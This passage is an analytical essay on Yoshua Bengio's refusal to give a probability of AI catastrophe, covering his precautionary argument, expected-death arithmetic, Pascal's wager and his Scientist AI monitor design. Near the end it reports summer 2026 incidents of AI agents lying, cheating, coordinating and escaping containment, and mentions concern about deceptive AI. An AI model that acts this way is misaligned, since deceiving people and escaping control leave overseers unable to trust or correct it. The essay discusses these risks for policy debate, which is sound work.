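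The note attached to the entry contradicted the 50 per cent figure, because it gave ABC's two inputs, one of which was Bengio's 50 per cent probability of human-level AI within a decade. The probability of catastrophe by that route could be just as high only if someone were certain to turn the AI against humanity and every defence failed. By November 2026, editors had restored 20 per cent and added Bengio's original words to the note. The host of the 80,000 Hours interview had also correctly recalled the figure as 20 per cent that year when he asked Bengio for a new one, which Bengio declined to give.

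## Why he declines to give a probability and argues from uncertainty

Near the end of the April 2026 interview, Wiblin reminded Bengio of the 20 per cent figure and asked whether it had gone up or down, or whether he was staying out of the "p(doom) game". According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Bengio said he would rather stay out, because there are no scientific data for calculating such a number and stating one makes "a big commitment about what's going to actually happen". He said the probability might be small or large, but much of that range was far too high for his taste.

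Bengio already lacked data when he gave numbers in 2023. In his August essay that year, he wrote that nobody has mathematical models of how research, technology and politics will develop over a decade, and that people have no statistics on what is safe because they have never dealt with machines smarter than themselves. Yet in the same essay he put 90 per cent confidence on his timeline, a month after giving ABC his 20 per cent estimate. Such degrees of belief don't require statistics. A lack of data is a good reason to treat numbers as tentative, but it doesn't explain why he later stopped giving them.

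His worry about commitment explains more of his reluctance to give a probability. In the essay, he compared overcommitted experts to machine learning models that fit the same data but disagree strongly where the data leave room for doubt. He told Wiblin that people who take a public position find it hard to retreat because they want to feel good about what they said before. He was talking about people who expect AI to turn out fine, but anyone known for a figure of 20 per cent faces the same pressure.

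Bengio gave up numerical estimates in stages, and by July 2024 he was relying on other people's. He wrote that experts' subjective probabilities are the only quantitative option, since nobody can simulate scientific and political change the way climatologists simulate the climate. He trusted one survey's median of 5 per cent "to some extent", much as he would trust economists' aggregate long-term predictions, but thought it too weak a basis for policy on its own.

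### The argument

In place of a number, Bengio offers an argument that he thinks works without one. As he put it to Wiblin, it runs roughly like this:

- Nobody knows the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. It could be 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent or 90 per cent.
- Respected experts disagree. Some are very worried and others think it will be fine.
- The harm would be terrible, and nobody could reverse the worst of it.
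- People should therefore take precautions, whatever the exact probability.

He had made the same case in 2023 with a story about two physicists, crediting the underlying point to Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10 per cent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction. He thought the cautious response was to play down that possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. Bengio concluded that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but decision-makers should take precautions before the evidence is in. He thinks people who dismiss AI risk confuse not knowing how likely an event is with knowing that it is unlikely.

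The story supports Bengio less than it seems to. It is persuasive partly because Fermi gave an estimate of 10 per cent, which is plainly too high to ignore. The feared event also happened, when Fermi's own team produced a chain reaction in 1942. And Szilard's precautions hastened another danger, because he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb, and that letter helped start the American bomb programme. Some Western governments reason about AI in the same way, fearing that China will get ahead if they slow down. Bengio replied in July 2024 that uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat every side, and that countries can afford to invest in both capability and safety if they start early enough.

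"Precaution" also covers demands of very different sizes. In April 2026 Bengio asked for much more spending on safety research and for incentives that would make companies behave better, which is a small demand compared with the stakes. In 2024 he wrote that a perfectly coordinated world could avoid every experiment with a non-trivial risk of creating uncontrolled AGI, which could mean stopping frontier AI research for years.

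### What "even 1 per cent" assumes

In October 2025 Bengio said that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction or of the destruction of democracies is unacceptable, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. That December he said on The Diary of a CEO that a 1 per cent chance would be "unbearable", adding that he chose the figure "just to give a number", according to Podcasts Distilled. He used the figure again with Wiblin.

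The remark sets a limit on acceptable risk but doesn't estimate the actual risk. The limit rules out the present course only if the actual risk exceeds it. Someone who believes the risk is one in a billion can accept Bengio's limit and keep building AI. Bengio is right that his argument doesn't need a best guess of the probability, but it does need a lower bound, at about 1 per cent or wherever the limit really lies.

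Disagreement among experts can provide that bound. In the 2023 essay he recommended the Bayesian approach of "aggregating all the views" that are consistent with facts and logic. If one expert says 20 per cent and another says zero, someone who trusts them equally gets 10 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, that person would have to give the worried expert less than 5 per cent of the weight. Few outsiders could justify giving the worried experts so little weight when they include Hinton and Bengio.

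The weighted average is itself a p(doom), so if Bengio followed his own advice from 2023, he would arrive at the kind of number he declined to give in 2026. He can avoid this by refusing to weight the experts, which leaves him with the whole range from 0.1 to 90 per cent. Under a cautious rule from decision theory, he would then judge each option by the least favourable probability in the range. But the lower figures would then make no difference, and anyone who could get an extreme estimate into the range would control the result.

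LeCun is the best known of the experts who are not worried. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This comparison doesn't make the risk negligible. Someone who puts nuclear holocaust at 5 per cent could agree with LeCun and still put AI catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, which is five times the lowest of Bengio's three examples. At that level, the two men could agree on precautions that require little sacrifice and still disagree completely about a pause.

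### What precaution costs

Bengio wrote in July 2024 that doubling life expectancy through medical breakthroughs would not be worth a gamble in which everyone might die or lose their freedom, so it may be better to slow down and "find the cure for cancer a bit later". Whether he is right depends on how likely each outcome is.

Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a delay would halve its probability. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths.

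| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Lives saved by halving it | Longest delay worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 4 million | 8 months |
| 1% | 80 million | 40 million | Just under 7 years |
| 90% | 7.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 600 years |

The inputs are invented, but the differences between the rows come from Bengio's own range. Under these assumptions, a ten-year pause would be well worth it at 90 per cent and a mistake at 1 per cent. Anyone who also counts future generations will see extinction as a much greater loss, which makes a longer delay worth accepting in every row.

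His conclusion holds "whatever the exact probability" only for measures with small downsides. More safety research and independent testing would be justified at any of his three probabilities. His own change of career would be too, and he told Wiblin that it doesn't matter whether he is optimistic or pessimistic, because what counts is what each person can do to "shift the needle". But a government choosing between a one-year pause and a ten-year one has to estimate the risk, at least roughly.

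Bengio said that as AI approaches superintelligence, people need safety on the scale of 99.999 per cent. Wiblin thought he himself would accept a somewhat lower level of safety, perhaps 99 per cent, because AI could help to reduce other dangers. Bengio answered that he was "only talking about deceptive behaviour". His standard therefore doesn't cover misuse or the concentration of power, and it isn't a target of one in 100,000 for p(doom).

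The clarification doesn't answer Wiblin's objection. If other dangers carried a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe during the years a delay would take, and AI would halve it, waiting would forgo a reduction of one percentage point. People would gain about the same amount by cutting the risk from AI itself from 1 per cent to almost nothing. Bengio also didn't say what the 99.999 per cent is a percentage of. The standard would be extraordinarily strict if it applied to a system's whole working life, but if it applied to each answer, a system that gave a billion answers a day could deceive people 10,000 times a day and still meet it.

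Earlier in the interview Wiblin had described the reasoning of many safety researchers. If careless development carries a 50 per cent chance of disaster, patching the worst faults might lower it to 10 per cent, a gain of 40 percentage points. Going from 10 per cent to zero gains another 10, so it is a quarter as valuable. Bengio replied that on a logarithmic scale the last step is "infinitely better". That is true of logarithms, but expected deaths depend on the probability itself, so Wiblin's arithmetic was better. Bengio's practical answer was stronger. People can pursue both approaches, he said, and trying a different one costs a fraction of what companies already spend. The exchange also shows that he doesn't simply minimise expected harm, since he finds even a 1 per cent risk intolerable and would still count a reduction to 10 per cent as a failure.

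### Pascal's wager

An argument that multiplies a vast loss by an unknown probability can be compared to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists because the loss from wrongly disbelieving is infinite. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero is enough to justify trying to avoid it, so the same reasoning would justify endless sacrifices to prevent extremely unlikely disasters.

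In July 2024 Bengio replied that the probabilities are not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a December 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction-level harm. He added that the losses needn't be infinite, because advanced AI could do enormous damage short of extinction. With moderate probabilities and finite losses, ordinary decision theory applies. This is a good answer, but its first part depends on the 5 per cent figure. Without it, a critic can again ask how Bengio knows the chance isn't one in a trillion.

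He weakened the reply in 2026, when he told Wiblin that "so long as it's not 10^-20, I'm not happy". Mammal species typically last around a million years, which suggests a natural extinction risk of very roughly one in a million per year. Bengio's figure is 100 trillion times smaller. No one could show that any technology meets it, and a person who demanded it would be making Pascal's wager. He was presumably exaggerating to show how little the exact figure matters to him, but the 1 per cent limit is far easier to defend.

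### The case for and against stating a number

A public row in September 2026 showed how people outside the field can react to such numbers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Many people called Hubinger's post a blunder or marketing ahead of the company's stock market listing.

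Unlike "it could be small, it could be large," Hubinger's figure named an event and a period, so people could compare it with risks they already refuse to take. Axios imagined Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was soon arranging a briefing for other senators. The figure doesn't account for all of this reaction, because Coxon's accusation spread widely too. A stated probability also lets outsiders see when an expert changes their mind and by how much, which they can no longer do with Bengio.

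The aircraft comparison also shows how such figures mislead. An aircraft maker's estimate would rest on tests and failure records, but Axios explained that inside an AI laboratory, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent. Hinton, who gives 10 to 20 per cent, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". People also tend to lose track of which event a figure refers to. Axios set Hinton's estimate, which it described as the chance of extinction, beside the 25 per cent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives of things going "really, really badly".

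Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued from uncertainty but still gave a probability. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent while "not claiming precision". He used the figure to show that the most basic debates remain unresolved. Much as Bengio does, he argued that people must act before anyone resolves them, and he wanted a pause. Giving a number is franker than refusing to answer, but 50 per cent is a poor way to express ignorance. Someone equally unsure could say 5 per cent, and readers can't tell whether 50 per cent means "nobody knows" or "as likely as not".

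On balance, the case for giving a probability is stronger, provided the event, period and conditions are stated with it. Declining to give one didn't protect Bengio from misquotation. Wikipedia still listed him at 50 per cent for a time, and he had offered no newer figure that might have corrected it. He could have given a range, as he did for timelines.

### What he still judges without figures

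Bengio still expresses his judgments about probability in words. In January 2026 he said that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year (Goldman, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix*). Three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could solve the problem, but he was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals.

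His confidence comes from a design he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of imitating people or trying to please them. Its training would reward only good explanations of past data, so he argues that it would have no goals of its own and no reason to deceive anyone. Developers could first use it to check other AI systems' actions and block any dangerous actions.

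Bengio declines to give a probability of global catastrophe, but his proposed Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a single action causes harm. It would give a confidence interval with each estimate and reject requests when its estimate was too unreliable. Society would choose the threshold for acceptable risk, which Bengio calls a normative choice. He thus accepts that a precautionary rule needs both an estimate and a limit, at least when a machine has to apply it.

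He credited the change to about eight months of mathematical work, which he says shows that such a system would have a vanishingly small chance of doing serious harm of its own accord. As of April, he had not published the mathematics. The guarantee also holds only if developers train a model from scratch, which is expensive, rather than take the cheaper route of adapting an existing one. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by then. In September, Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars, RTL Today reported. Bengio conceded to Goldman that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism.

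Even complete success would remove only part of the danger. In the illustrative version of his 2023 formula, eliminating dangerously misaligned AI but not deliberate misuse lowers the result from 20 to 12 per cent. That assumes every developer adopts the safe design, and Bengio told Wiblin that companies were too absorbed in competing to pay much attention to it. In early 2026 he told Transformer, a publication about AI, that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage the risks. He can believe this and still be more optimistic than before, because his optimism is about whether a solution exists, not whether it will arrive in time.

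By April he thought it "probably even more likely" that a small group would use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship than that people would lose control of AI. He feared that such a regime would be much harder to remove than the dictatorships of the twentieth century, because AI could watch citizens, shape their opinions and supply decisive weapons. He said he ranked the risks this way because he now saw a way to avoid unintended loss of control. The order may have changed mainly because he thought loss of control had become less likely. The ranking also depends on people using his solution, Scientist AI, so anyone who doubts that solution has less reason to accept the ranking. Because his definition of catastrophe includes severe damage to democracy, a lower risk of losing control need not mean a much lower p(doom).

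Bengio sounded more worried after the incidents of summer 2026, but he still gave no probability. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that had escaped containment and pursued goals nobody had specified. Such cases supply some of the data he said were missing, but only about misbehaviour, not about how often it would lead to catastrophe. He told AFP that month that the destruction of humanity was "one extreme", and that shutting down a banking system would already be very serious. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September, he called the dangers "real and imminent" and the future "uncertain and debated". He listed misuse, concentration of power and loss of control without ranking them, and said he was confident that people can create AI that stays under their control. In late November, *"We're racing towards huge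 dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (Raviv, 2026) again quoted a warning without a figure.

In the UN speech he also proposed that developers prove to independent experts that a system is safe before they train or deploy it. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, so critics would no longer have to show how large the risk is. He wanted developers to carry liability insurance as well. Insurers can't set a premium without estimating how likely a loss is, so his proposal would require someone to estimate the probability of at least some of these risks.
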